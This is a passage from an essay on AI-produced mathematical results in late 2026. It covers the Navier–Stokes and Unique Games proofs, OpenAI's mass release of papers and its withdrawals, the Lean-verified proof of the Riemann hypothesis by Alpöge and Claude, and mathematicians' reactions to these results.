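and the speed doubles in each of them, so it becomes infinite after 4/3 seconds. Leray had suggested something simpler, a flow that shrinks continuously and keeps exactly the same shape, but mathematicians ruled this out in the 1990s under fairly general conditions.

Nobody has a formula for such a repeating flow, so a computer finds an approximate flow that almost satisfies the equations, and the proof shows that an exact solution lies close to it. This approach is more like the computer-assisted work that followed Hou and Luo's simulations than the layered method Alpöge and Buckmaster started with.

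The same day, the two of them and Matei Coiculescu released a proof of blowup for the Euler equations without a force. OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for the Euler Equation* had already proved this in September, but the November paper mattered more because people could read it.

### How far mathematicians had read the proofs

On 3 September, before any of the announcements, Tao (2026) worried that a mainly AI-generated solution might spoil the Navier–Stokes problem as a source of further advances. He pointed out that a proof would make little difference to weather forecasting, because the practical strengths and limits of computer models of fluids were already well understood. Most of the benefit would have to come from new mathematical ideas.

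There was little sign of that benefit in the first weeks. Brumfiel (2026), in *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*, reported for NPR on 22 September that mathematicians said they were learning little from the solution. De Toffoli and Duede had argued ten days earlier that OpenAI had produced an answer but not yet a solution, since a solution needs a proof that people can understand and build on. That seems too harsh, since the paper opens with a readable physical explanation. But that explanation gives readers far less than a working knowledge of the other 160 pages, and the paper was four days old when De Toffoli and Duede wrote.

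Some people did work through it. *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part I* (2026), which reworks the construction, appeared in September, and *A Simplified Proof of Finite-time Blowup of Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing* (2026) followed in November. Both refer readers especially to the parts of OpenAI's paper that construct the vortex. *Self-similar swirl between contracting porous walls* (2026) uses OpenAI's rescaling of space and time to re-examine an exact solution from 1998. The use is modest, since OpenAI's theorem isn't about fluids between walls, but it came within weeks.

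Alpöge and Buckmaster's own work gives a better idea of how long it takes to make an AI proof readable. They called an early version of their September results "the worst writeup we had ever seen in the history of mathematics". They spent weeks rewriting it, and Buckmaster still described the Euler paper as "AI slop" when they released it. Yet he explained the main ideas to Tao by phone in half an hour, though Tao said he needed to do more work to digest them.

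In November Tao ranked the new results by how well people had digested them. He put the Euler paper first because its proof was human-readable. The Navier–Stokes paper was readable only in a technical sense. Its general strategy was clear, but someone still had to write a professional version. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, released the same day, came last because it existed only in Lean.

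## October 2026: 722 papers and the word “mathocalypse”

The Navier–Stokes announcement had given mathematicians one long AI-written paper to read, and on 6 October OpenAI published 722 more. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), these preprints (papers not yet reviewed by a journal) covered 372 problems, and the company put them on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. A problem often has several papers, one for the main theorem and others for related results. The next day Aaronson wrote a blog post about the release, *The Mathocalypse* (2026), and Benzon used the word in the title of his essay.

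### How OpenAI got the results

OpenAI began training the model on 28 August. By 21 September, when the company published *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, the model had solved more than 100 long-standing open problems, at a pace that surprised OpenAI's mathematicians.

OpenAI had used about 10,000 agents for Navier–Stokes, but the October results took far less computing. Dent (2026) reported for Engadget, in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, that most came from a single prompt to a single agent. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* gives an average of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, a paid version of its chatbot. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, estimate very roughly that this costs between $100 and $1,000. At that price, money hardly limits the supply of proofs, and people will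 fall further behind unless they find faster ways to understand them.

OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). So OpenAI reported progress on about one in eleven. Leech and colleagues call this "insanely impressive", but note that the company had earlier announced a 45 per cent success rate. The two rates are hard to compare without knowing how OpenAI chose the problems each time.

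By their count, OpenAI claims full solutions to 63 per cent of the 372 problems and solutions of special cases for another 27 per cent. Only 78 of the results, or 21 per cent, are counterexamples. One might have expected more, since a computer can sometimes find a counterexample by searching many cases, whereas a general proof has to cover all of them.

Complete Lean proofs came with 42 per cent of the results. The rest were only in prose, and OpenAI warned in its notes that "some of the unformalized results could have issues". The warning appears in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of part of the release on the computer scientist Lance Fortnow's website. Leech and colleagues wrote on 10 October that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements in the Lean proofs matched the original problems. OpenAI published its prompts and a summary of the model's reasoning for only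 ten results.

Some of the problems are easy to state. One is to find the smallest number of colours needed to colour every point of the plane so that no two points exactly one centimetre apart have the same colour. Seven are enough, and mathematicians have known since 2018 that four are not. One of the October papers is a proof that five are not enough either, so the answer is six or seven.

Another paper extends Hilbert's tenth problem, from his list of 1900. The equation y² = x³ − 2, for example, has the whole-number solution x = 3, y = 5. Hilbert wanted a method to decide whether each equation of this general kind has a whole-number solution. Mathematicians proved in 1970 that no such method exists, but the same question for fractions stayed open. The October paper concludes that no method exists for fractions either. Aaronson called the question about fractions arguably the biggest open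 problem in computability theory, the study of what computers can do in principle.

The release also includes a partial result on the Riemann hypothesis, and Leech and colleagues rank this result among the release's most important. It rules out exceptions to the hypothesis in a region where nobody had done so before. They note that OpenAI did not use its standard procedure to get the result, and infer that it took much more than three hours of computing.

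The practical gains are sometimes tiny. One paper gives a method for multiplying large whole numbers in fewer than n log n steps, where n is the number of digits, and another does the same for the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies. Aaronson gives the new running time as n times log n to the power 0.9999999999999, "give or take some 9's". No engineer will notice the difference, but the n log n barrier had stood since the 1960s. In November, OpenAI found a much better method for the Fourier transform.

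### The advisory group

OpenAI consulted the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence about the release. The group is an independent committee of senior mathematicians at the Institute for Advanced Study, and its members include the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers and the physicist Edward Witten.

Aaronson's statement that OpenAI released the results on the group's recommendation is only partly right. The group published its recommendations on 29 September, after it learned that OpenAI was holding many unpublished results. Buzzard quotes from them in *To grieve, or not to grieve?* (2026), a post on the Xena blog. The group said its members "do not endorse this practice", and asked AI companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that outsiders cannot use. It then asked the companies to release their results responsibly and to help pay for the work of understanding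 them.

OpenAI followed much of the group's advice on publication. It set up procedures for revising and citing the papers, promised to improve the writing in future releases, and said it would fund workshops and conferences on the major results. But in the same statement, OpenAI said it was important to keep evaluating its internal models on mathematics, which the group had asked it to stop doing.

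### Withdrawals and revisions

OpenAI withdrew three of the papers on 7 October, less than 24 hours after the release. Retraction Watch attributes the withdrawals to a sign error, a plus where there should have been a minus or the reverse. The error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on. One of the three concerned Weil classes, a test case for the Hodge conjecture, which is another of the Millennium problems.

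The company also revised 14 other papers. The Chinese financial news site 金融界 (2026), in *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文*, reported that the revisions included repaired proofs, corrected statements, clearer assumptions and an updated citation. A spokesperson told reporters that OpenAI welcomed scrutiny from mathematicians, would correct errors promptly, and would withdraw any paper it could not repair.

Three withdrawals out of 722 is a low rate, and Leech and colleagues consider repairs like the other 14 normal in research mathematics. But the count covers only the first days, when hardly anyone had read the papers. A complete Lean proof would have exposed a sign error like this one, so any others like it are most likely in the papers without Lean proofs.

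The withdrawals also showed that one mistake can undermine several results. The same could happen elsewhere in the release. For example, the paper on Hilbert's tenth problem depends on two other papers released the same day, both of which Leech and colleagues listed as unconfirmed.

### The Unique Games Conjecture

The Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002, is about a kind of puzzle in which each unknown must take one of k values, say the numbers from 0 to k − 1. Each rule connects two unknowns so that the value of either determines the value of the other, which is why Khot called the puzzles "unique" games.

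Here is a small puzzle with three values, 0, 1 and 2, where counting wraps round so that 3 is the same as 0:

y = x + 1, z = y + 1, x = z + 1

If x = 0, the first rule gives y = 1, the second gives z = 2, and the third gives x = 3, which is 0, so all three rules hold. If the last rule becomes x = z + 2, starting from x = 0 leads back to x = 4, which is 1, and the other starting values fail in the same way. No choice of values then satisfies more than two of the three rules.

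When all the rules of a puzzle can hold at once, finding the values is easy even with millions of unknowns. A solver can pick a value for one unknown, use the rules to work out its neighbours, then their neighbours, and so on. If this leads to a contradiction, the solver starts again with another of the k possible values, so each connected part of the puzzle takes at most k attempts.

The method breaks down if only 99 per cent of the rules can hold together. Any chain of deductions that passes through a bad rule gives wrong values from there on, and nothing marks out the bad rules in advance. Khot conjectured that every other fast method breaks down too, even if one asks for much less than a solution. In exact terms, for any small positive numbers ε and δ there is a number of values k for which it is NP-hard to tell apart

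puzzles in which some choice of values satisfies at least 1 − ε of the rules

puzzles in which no choice satisfies more than δ of them

An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. No NP-hard problem has a fast algorithm unless P = NP, which most experts doubt. The number k must grow as δ shrinks, because choosing all the values at random satisfies an average of one in every k rules. If δ is 1 per cent, k must be at least 100.

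People cared about the conjecture mainly because so much followed from it. The Max-Cut problem, for example, is to divide the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. Finding the best division is NP-hard, but in the 1990s Michel Goemans and David Williamson found a fast method that always gets at least 87.8 per cent of the maximum number of links. Nobody could improve on that figure, and if Khot was right, any better guarantee is NP-hard. His conjecture also implied similar limits for many other problems.

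In 2018 Khot, Dor Minzer and Muli Safra completed a proof of a weaker version, in which the good puzzles have half of their rules satisfied instead of nearly all. Minzer, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, was still working on the full conjecture when a friend texted him on 11 September 2026 to ask whether he was close to settling it. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof, Researchers Raced* (2026) recounts that he thought it was a joke until more messages arrived. OpenAI was rumoured to have a proof, and three computer scientists rushed to publish a milestone result of their own before it came out.

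### What the proof constructs

OpenAI's paper, dated 23 September, constructs a reduction, a fast procedure that turns one problem into another. It starts from 3SAT, a standard NP-hard problem. A 3SAT formula is a list of conditions such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true", and the problem is to decide whether all of them can hold together. According to the abstract in *OpenAI Math Collection*, the procedure turns every formula into a unique game. If the formula can be satisfied, some choice of values satisfies at least a fraction 1 − ε of the game's rules, and otherwise no choice satisfies more than a fraction δ. A fast way to tell the two kinds of game apart would therefore solve 3SAT quickly.

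Reductions like this usually have two stages. The first uses known theorems to turn the formula into an intermediate puzzle whose rules are not yet unique. The second replaces each unknown in that puzzle with a long table of new unknowns that encode its value very repetitively. The rules of the final puzzle are spot checks on these tables.

The best-known code of this kind is the "long code", which has one table entry for every string of k bits. It encodes the value i by filling each string's entry with that string's ith bit. With k = 3, for example, the table for the value 2 has a 1 in the entry for 011, because its second bit is 1, and a 0 in the entry for 101.

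A noise test checks such a table by picking a string at random, flipping each of its bits with probability 1 per cent, and checking that the table's entries for the old and new strings are equal. In a correct table the two entries differ only if the ith bit flipped, so the table passes 99 per cent of the time. A table that gives the majority bit of each string encodes no value, and when k is large it passes only about 94 per cent of the time. A table with the same bit everywhere would always pass, so the designer has to exclude such tables in another way. The rule that the two entries must be equal is also of the unique kind, since either entry determines the other. With more than two possible entries, the designer can make the gap between the pass rates of correct and incorrect tables much wider.

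The codes people had tried did not lead to a proof of the full conjecture. OpenAI's proof uses a new code, again with a noise test, and builds it recursively, by repeatedly applying a construction to its own output.

The proof came with a formal version in Lean and is among the ten results with a summary of the model's reasoning. OpenAI also released separate papers that prove, without relying on the conjecture, that beating Goemans and Williamson's figure for Max-Cut is NP-hard and that a similar limit applies to Vertex Cover. These are the consequences people most wanted, and they would still hold if someone found a mistake in the main paper.

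### Dana Moshkovitz's first reading

Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist at the University of Texas at Austin who is married to Aaronson, was one of the first people to try reading the proof. She had worked towards proving the conjecture for as long as he had known her. On the evening of the release she sent him a series of text messages, which he published the next day.

Moshkovitz thought the paper was terribly written. It reminded her of "something written by someone who's on psychedelics", and she thought it was impossible to read without AI help. Many of the citations seemed irrelevant. The paper drew on earlier work without explaining why it could be used despite known impossibility results (theorems that rule out certain approaches), and that explanation is the first thing an expert in the field looks for.

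She also wanted the completeness and soundness of the noise test, which are how often correct tables pass and how often bad ones do (99 and about 94 per cent in the example above). Any reader needs both figures to follow the argument. Moshkovitz got reasonable values by asking OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which had to combine claims from all over the paper.

The code at the centre of the proof was unlike any she knew. She called it "some alien craziness", and still suspected that another proof existed, with a more natural code based on half-spaces. But she also wrote that there was "a lot for us to learn from the aliens", and imagined a heavenly future for mathematicians with creative ideas, which AI could help them check and carry out.

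These texts are from one person on one evening, and she may have changed her mind since. They are still good evidence of the paper's difficulty, because few people were better prepared to read it. They also fit both parts of Benzon's title, since Moshkovitz saw something valuable in the paper but could barely understand it.

### Aaronson and Buzzard

Aaronson begins his post with his and Moshkovitz's nine-year-old son taunting her because a robot had solved her problem, "mommy, I heard you got *cooked*!" He describes 6 October as surely one of the biggest days in mathematical history and lists a dozen results that he calls treasures from Aladdin's cave, any one of which he thought could have been the result of the year in some area. One answers a question that he and Greg Kuperberg posed in 2007, and the answer is the opposite of what most had expected. He also warns that apparently almost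 none of the proofs had yet been understood by any human.

He meant "mathocalypse", a blend of mathematics and apocalypse, with some dismay as well as delight. He had been gloomier three weeks earlier in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026), a post about AI in general. He wrote there that the "Singularity" (the point at which AI progress runs away from human control or understanding) had already started. He thought a sceptic from 2006 would have agreed if shown the news of 2026, and he summed up his position with a scream, written as three lines of the letter A. He did not expect anyone to need him to prove a theorem ever again, and he no longer knew what to tell graduate students about careers.

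Buzzard was much happier. In his 1 October post, five days before the release, he says he wakes up every morning excited about the future of his field. Many of his colleagues were upset, and he finds the first four of the five stages of grief well represented among them.

He puts the Association for Human Mathematics under denial. Its members promise not to publish AI-generated work, and some give up AI in research altogether. One member, the Fields medallist Peter Scholze, has said he will not use AI and will "die on that hill". The anger comes from people such as the mathematician Vladimir Lazić, and the advisory group's recommendations are an example of bargaining. For depression, Buzzard mentions a postdoc who was thinking of leaving research, and a doctoral student who had been stuck on a problem and watched ChatGPT solve it at the first attempt.

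Buzzard says he doesn't mean the list as criticism, and expects some of these people to deny that they are grieving. They would have a point. Scholze and the Association do not deny that AI can prove hard theorems but object to what it is doing to mathematics, and whether they are right doesn't depend on their mood.

Buzzard himself relays one of Scholze's better arguments. Elliptic curves are a family of equations, and the "rank" of a curve measures how rich its solutions in fractions are. When Noam Elkies and Zev Klagsbrun found a curve of rank 29, they gave a geometric explanation. The new curves of rank 30 and 31 came with only their equations, and Scholze said people had not really learned anything from them.

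Some people on social media accuse mathematicians of moving the goalposts by insisting that understanding was the aim only after AI had started proving the theorems. Buzzard replies that experts have known for decades that the prize-winning results bring new understanding as well as a theorem. But he admits that a few years ago many mathematicians would have agreed that the biggest prizes go to whoever proves the hardest theorems. Both can be true, because proving hard theorems used to bring new understanding.

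### Did anyone ask for this?

The Association for Human Mathematics responded to the release on 7 October. Terence Tao reposted its response as a guest post on his blog, under the title *AHM Statement on OpenAI’s October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026). "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done," the Association wrote, and it accused OpenAI of claiming legitimacy from the advisory group while ignoring the group's central request. According to 金融界, the Association also called the publication of more than 700 documents at once a display of power and urged mathematicians to stop working with the company.

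Aaronson answered the complaint by saying that open problems are open to anyone. Mathematics has always worked this way. Publishing a problem invites other people to solve it, and Perelman did not need permission to finish what Thurston had begun.

This answers the complaint that nobody asked for the work, but not the Association's other objections. The advisory group had asked OpenAI to stop testing advanced problems on its private models, and the company said it would continue. In practice, the problems were also not equally open to everyone, because OpenAI had not released the model that solved them, though it said it was working on a release. And a mathematician who solves a famous problem usually spends years explaining the solution in lectures and answering questions about it. OpenAI released results on 372 problems in one day and left most of the explaining to other people.

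## November 2026: the computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician who had worked on fluid equations with Buckmaster, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. OpenAI had released papers in October, though they were hard to read, whereas Alpöge released this proof only as computer code. Many mathematicians considered the hypothesis the most important open problem in their subject. It concerns how evenly the prime numbers (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and so on) are spread among the whole numbers.

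### The zeta function and the primes

The hypothesis is about the zeta function, which starts out as a sum over all the whole numbers:

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

If s = 2, the total is π²/6, or about 1.645, as Leonhard Euler found in 1734. If s is 1 or less, there is no finite total. Euler also noticed that the same function is a product with one factor for each prime:

ζ(s) = 1/(1 − 1/2ˢ) × 1/(1 − 1/3ˢ) × 1/(1 − 1/5ˢ) × …

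The factor for 2 equals 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/4ˢ + 1/8ˢ + … and the factor for 3 equals 1 + 1/3ˢ + 1/9ˢ + … Multiplying these two gives one term for every number with no prime factors other than 2 and 3. The term for 12, for instance, comes from 1/4ˢ × 1/3ˢ. Every whole number breaks down into primes in only one way, so multiplying the factors for all the primes gives each term of the original sum exactly once. This lets mathematicians study the primes through ζ.

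In 1859 Riemann let s be a complex number a + bi, which one can picture as the point a across and b up on a plane. The number a is the real part of s. The sum works only when a is greater than 1, but there is exactly one smooth way to extend the function to the rest of the plane, except the point s = 1. Dunn (2026), in *The Riemann Hypothesis, drawn*, compares this to the way a short arc of a circle determines the rest of the circle.

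The extended function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and mathematicians call these zeros trivial because they are easy to find. According to *The Riemann Hypothesis and other unsolved problems* (Evans, 2025), all the other zeros lie in the strip where the real part is between 0 and 1. They are arranged symmetrically, since whenever s is one of these zeros, so is 1 − s. The Riemann hypothesis is that all the zeros in the strip lie on the line down its middle, where the real part is 1/2. Riemann wrote that he had put aside the search for a proof "after some fleeting vain attempts".

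The zeros matter because they determine the error in an estimate of the number of primes up to x. Near a large number x, roughly one number in every ln x is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. Adding up 1/ln t over all t from 2 to x gives the estimate, called the logarithmic integral. For x = 1,000,000, it is about 78,627, only 129 more than the true count of 78,498.

Riemann found an exact formula in which each zero adds a wave to the estimate. A zero with real part a adds a wave whose height grows roughly as x to the power a. If every a is 1/2, the error is never much larger than the square root of x. In exact terms, the hypothesis implies that for x above 2,657 the error is less than

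√x × ln x / 8π

which is about 550 when x is a million. A zero with real part 3/4 would eventually produce far larger errors. If x is a trillion, its square root is a million, but x to the power 3/4 is a billion. Computers had located trillions of zeros before 2026, all of them on the line, but that did not amount to a proof.

### The announcement

Alpöge posted a four-page note on his website together with about 17 million lines of Lean. Maier (2026) points out in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* that every year people claim to have proved the hypothesis, and almost all of them are wrong. But Alpöge was a serious number theorist who had been a junior fellow of the Harvard Society of Fellows before he joined Anthropic, and anyone with a large enough computer could check the code.

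He had a prose version, but it ran to more than 250,000 pages and he thought it unfit to publish. He also said he had not yet mastered much of the mathematics in the proof, and promised to learn it and write it up properly.

The work took about six weeks, from early October to the night of Sunday 15 November. Alpöge said that he chose the general approach, which combined two ideas from a simpler problem, and that Claude was far ahead of him by the end. In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, the number theorist Frank Calegari, writing as Persiflage (2026), said that Alpöge was perhaps better than anyone at getting new theorems out of AI. Calegari did not know how much of this was due to skill and how much to better models and more computing power, but supposed it was some of both.

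Few people had expected the hypothesis to be proved so soon. In August, a research version of Claude had proved a lesser result about the primes, which Anthropic described as an unintended by-product of asking it about the hypothesis. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* called that result a major advance but reported that the hypothesis was no closer to a solution. In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, the neuroscientist Tony Zador recalls a podcast Tao appeared on in October, five weeks before the proof came out. According to Zador, Tao said the problem was still beyond AI and predicted that humans and AI together would make further progress around 2050.

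On the same day, Ravi Vakil, the president of the American Mathematical Society, announced on his blog that Alessandro Masullo had a proof of the general form of the hypothesis, and the press reported a battle between humans and machines. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that Masullo's manuscript is 940 pages long and, by Masullo's own account, far from ready. Calegari thought Vakil should not have lent the claim his authority.

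### Which form of the hypothesis they proved

The release contains five theorems. One is the Riemann hypothesis itself, and the others include the same statement for a large family of related functions, the Dirichlet L-functions. One of these is

1 − 1/3ˢ + 1/5ˢ − 1/7ˢ + …

where the sign is plus for numbers that leave remainder 1 when divided by 4, and minus for those that leave remainder 3. The zeros of this function govern how evenly the primes divide between the two kinds. Dirichlet used such functions in his 1837 proof about primes ending in 7.

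Mathematicians call the statement for all Dirichlet L-functions the generalised Riemann hypothesis. They also use that name for broader statements, but Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, specifies that it has only the narrower meaning here. The release does not include the extended Riemann hypothesis, which concerns similar functions for more general number systems, though Alpöge expected to prove that too with more time.

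### How people checked it

The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof of the Riemann hypothesis after about a day, using the four questions from Buzzard's post on the Xena blog. Twelve referees had earlier spent more than four years on the proof of the Kepler conjecture without becoming certain it was correct.

People had to judge whether the Lean statement really is the Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge and Claude took it from Mathlib, where experts in Lean and number theory had examined it carefully. The statement is that if s is a complex number with ζ(s) = 0, and s is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is 1/2. Excluding s = 1 doesn't change the meaning. ζ has no value there, but Lean gives every function a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns it an artificial one, which is not zero. The communities put the statement in a separate file that relies only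 on Mathlib, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proves exactly that statement.

The statements about Dirichlet L-functions needed more care because they came with the release. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* goes through them clause by clause. They cover only zeros whose real part is strictly greater than 0, and this restriction is essential. If one takes all the multiples of 2 out of the zeta function, for example, the result is a Dirichlet L-function equal to

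(1 − 1/2ˢ) × ζ(s)

The bracket is zero whenever 2ˢ = 1, which happens at infinitely many points with real part 0. These are genuine zeros, but the hypothesis does not concern them, and a statement of it that included them would be false. The communities' certificate mentions only the Riemann hypothesis. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, explains why the Lean statements of the other hypotheses mean what they should.

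Andrew Sutherland, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published a log of the mechanical checks. By the evening of 20 November, all 175,187 files had compiled without errors. He had also confirmed that the theorems use only Lean's three standard axioms, which rules out hidden assumptions and unfinished steps. Lean is a programming language, so a malicious file could in theory interfere with the program checking it. The checkers therefore worked from an exported list of the proof's steps, which cannot run any code.

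Nanoda, a checker written in the programming language Rust, accepted the whole proof in 28 minutes, and Breitner's con-leche took just over three. A third checker, lean4lean, could not finish five files until Sutherland raised its limit on calculation length. The copies of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean could not check the proof because they were too old to handle one kind of definition in it. A newer con-leche accepted it the same evening, and the communities' statement the next day listed con-ron among the checkers used. Michael Rubinstein repeated the main checks at the University of Waterloo and finished on 21 November.

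Claude's involvement in both the proof and its checking is a possible reason for doubt. According to de Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, Claude also wrote con-leche and the proof that it is sound, under heavy supervision by Breitner. Sutherland and Rubinstein both ran their checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. But Lean's official kernel checks that soundness proof, other people developed nanoda and lean4lean separately, and dozens of people compiled the code for themselves. For the theorem to be false, all these programs would have to be wrong about the same proof.

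In principle, the proof could still be wrong. De Moura, who created Lean, mentions bugs in the software that turns con-leche into a running program. To guard against these, Breitner had con-leche translated into Rust, which uses different software. The translation is called con-ron. A contradiction in set theory would also undermine the guarantee, along with most of modern mathematics. A few days later, in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, a post about another AI proof, Aaronson (2026) wrote that Lean certifies correctness well beyond what journals normally demand.

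### Seventeen million lines, or 76,000

Benzon cites the proof's length as evidence that people cannot read it. He says the proof has 17 million lines and refers to a 300,000-line version by Luke Sernau, which he had only seen mentioned. Both figures are correct.

The original code is about seven times as long as Mathlib, according to Jay (2026), in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, and only one of its files contains comments for human readers. The final argument takes up 6.6 per cent of the code, which is still more than a million lines. The rest builds the tools it needs, including much established mathematics that nobody had yet put into Lean. Volunteers tried to shorten the code by deleting everything the main theorems don't use, but this removed at most about 8 per cent, and they never got the shortened version to compile.

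Sernau, a researcher at Anthropic, instead rewrote the proof with colleagues and Claude. On 25 November he released two editions. The readable edition, which is the one Benzon had heard of, has about 300,000 lines of code as well as explanations and guides for people. The compact edition has about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5 per cent of the original, and an ordinary computer with 12 processor cores can check it in an hour or two. Rubinstein found that the compact edition's five theorems are identical to the original ones, and all six checkers he ran accepted it.

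The length of the first version is poor evidence of how hard the proof is to understand. Anthropic reported that Claude's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is 13 million lines long, though specialists had understood that theorem's proof for decades. Much of the length evidently comes from the way Claude writes Lean. Alpöge had predicted that others would soon simplify the argument enormously, and the code shrank more than two-hundredfold within five days.

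Benzon's conclusion still holds for the shorter versions. Using the ratio of lines to pages in the original, Jay estimates that the compact edition corresponds to just under 1,300 pages of ordinary mathematics. This is probably too low, because Sernau's team wrote that edition in as few lines as possible, so each line contains more. Even the readable edition is more than half as long as the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, and few people learn mathematics by reading code.

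De Toffoli and Duede go further in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, arguing that an argument must give people insight to count as a proof. On that definition, Alpöge and Claude had not proved the hypothesis by the end of November, but this disagreement is about the word "proof" and gives no reason to doubt that the hypothesis is true.

### The ideas people have extracted

People began working out the argument's structure within hours. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an online guide, divides it into one very hard estimate and two steps that specialists already understood well.

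The estimate is about a sum over the primes and their powers. Let Λ(n) be ln p if n is a power of a prime p, and 0 otherwise. Then define

G(y) = Σ Λ(n)(y/n − 1) − y ln y + (1 + γ)y

where the sum runs over all n up to y, and γ is a constant, about 0.577. The terms after the sum cancel its main growth. At y = 10, the numbers that count are 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 8 and 9, and G comes to about 1.861. If the Riemann hypothesis is true, G(y) always stays within about 0.046 × √y of 1.838, so at y = 10 it may be off by 0.15 and is actually off by 0.02.

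Alpöge and Claude proved this indirectly, using only an upper limit on certain combinations of such sums. They showed that these combinations cannot rise much above √y anywhere in a stretch from Y to Y^(3/2), for example from 10,000 to 1,000,000, and that there are such stretches as far out as one likes.

If some zero had a real part a greater than 1/2, it would add a wave of height about y to the power a. The stretches are long enough to contain many of the wave's peaks, so it would exceed the limit somewhere. Therefore, no such zero exists. A zero s to the left of the middle line is also impossible, because its mirror image 1 − s would be a zero on the right. All the zeros in question must therefore be on the line.

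Almost all the difficulty is in the upper limit. Alpöge traces the idea to Sergei Stepanov, who found a way to prove a simpler analogue of the Riemann hypothesis by counting solutions of equations in finite number systems. Stepanov constructed a polynomial that is zero many times over at each solution, just as (x − 3)² is zero twice over at x = 3. A polynomial cannot have more zeros than its degree, counting repetitions. If it has degree 1,000 and is zero 20 times over at each solution, there are at most 50 solutions.

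The method gets its strength from the repetitions, which are very hard to imitate with whole numbers. Derivatives can be used to test for repetitions in a polynomial, but whole numbers have no obvious derivative. Alpöge and Claude used theta lifts, a standard operation that turns one highly symmetric function into another. They chained many lifts together, with each acting as one more repetition. Alpöge was astonished when Claude proposed a chain of about √x lifts for a sum of length x, and thought that this alone would shock other mathematicians.

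Rubinstein has tried to write the argument out for human readers, with help from Claude, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini. His 265-page draft of 22 November covers only the original hypothesis. It shows in classical language how the hypothesis follows from an upper limit of this kind, then reduces the upper limit to thirteen further statements. It proves none of these outright, so two days after the announcement the hardest part was still available only in Lean. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* describes hundreds of mathematicians crowding into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December to hear Thorne talk about the proof.

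### The prize

The Riemann hypothesis is another of the Clay Mathematics Institute's million-dollar problems. Radar Digital's *Riemann hypothesis proof with Claude is certified in Lean* (2026) reported on 25 November that the institute had not yet recognised the proof. The institute's rules have long required publication in a recognised outlet, followed by two years in which mathematicians come to accept the solution. It is unclear how these rules apply to a proof that has no paper.

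## Ngô, Tao and the case for calling the results a gift

Benzon found relief in remarks that Ngô Bảo Châu made on 21 November, the day after Alpöge announced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Ngô won his Fields Medal in 2010 for proving the fundamental lemma, which other mathematicians had assumed in their work for years. His proof used geometry that Nigel Hitchin had developed from equations in physics, so number theorists gained new tools as well as the theorem. Benzon's case for calling the AI results a gift starts from Ngô's claim that theorems and new tools no longer arrive together.

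### Ngô on the end of a contest

Ngô argued that mathematicians competed to prove hard conjectures because success was a good measure of how well someone understood the subject. Machines can now prove such conjectures without passing any understanding on to people. He said the competition has therefore lost its point, and that mathematicians should study what the machines produce the way scientists study nature or data.

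The measure was never exact, as the four-colour theorem had already shown, but it used to be a fair guide and no longer is. In *Math 2.0*, the slides for a lecture at the California Institute of Technology on 9 October, Tao (2026) notes that the person who prompts an AI system to solve an open problem increasingly often needs no special expertise.

The Riemann hypothesis can be proved for the first time only once, so mathematical research is unlike running, where people can race again every year even though cars are faster. Contests with set problems, such as the International Mathematical Olympiad for school students, can carry on as before. Ngô won two gold medals there as a teenager and sees nothing wrong with training for it. But according to VietNamNet's *Ngo Bao Chau* (2026), he plans a summer school in 2027 for gifted students who do not excel at such competitions, where they could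 explore mathematics with the help of AI.

VnExpress' *GS Ngô Bảo Châu* (2026) reports that the Riemann proof astonished Ngô, who also spoke about it at a meeting in Hanoi on 27 November. He said that most earlier AI solutions had depended on progress made by people, but that the Riemann hypothesis had seemed hopeless, with no significant advance in 50 years. He compared the proof to the opening of a "huge library" for mathematicians to explore, since even Alpöge did not yet fully understand it.

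He also did not expect mathematics to die. He argued that machines may calculate and find moves better than people, but they have no need to understand anything, so it is still up to people to ask the meaningful questions. "We are the ones who know what we want to understand," he told VietNamNet. This is convincing as a statement about what people want, but weaker as a forecast about who will ask the best questions, because a machine could suggest a good question without wanting the answer.

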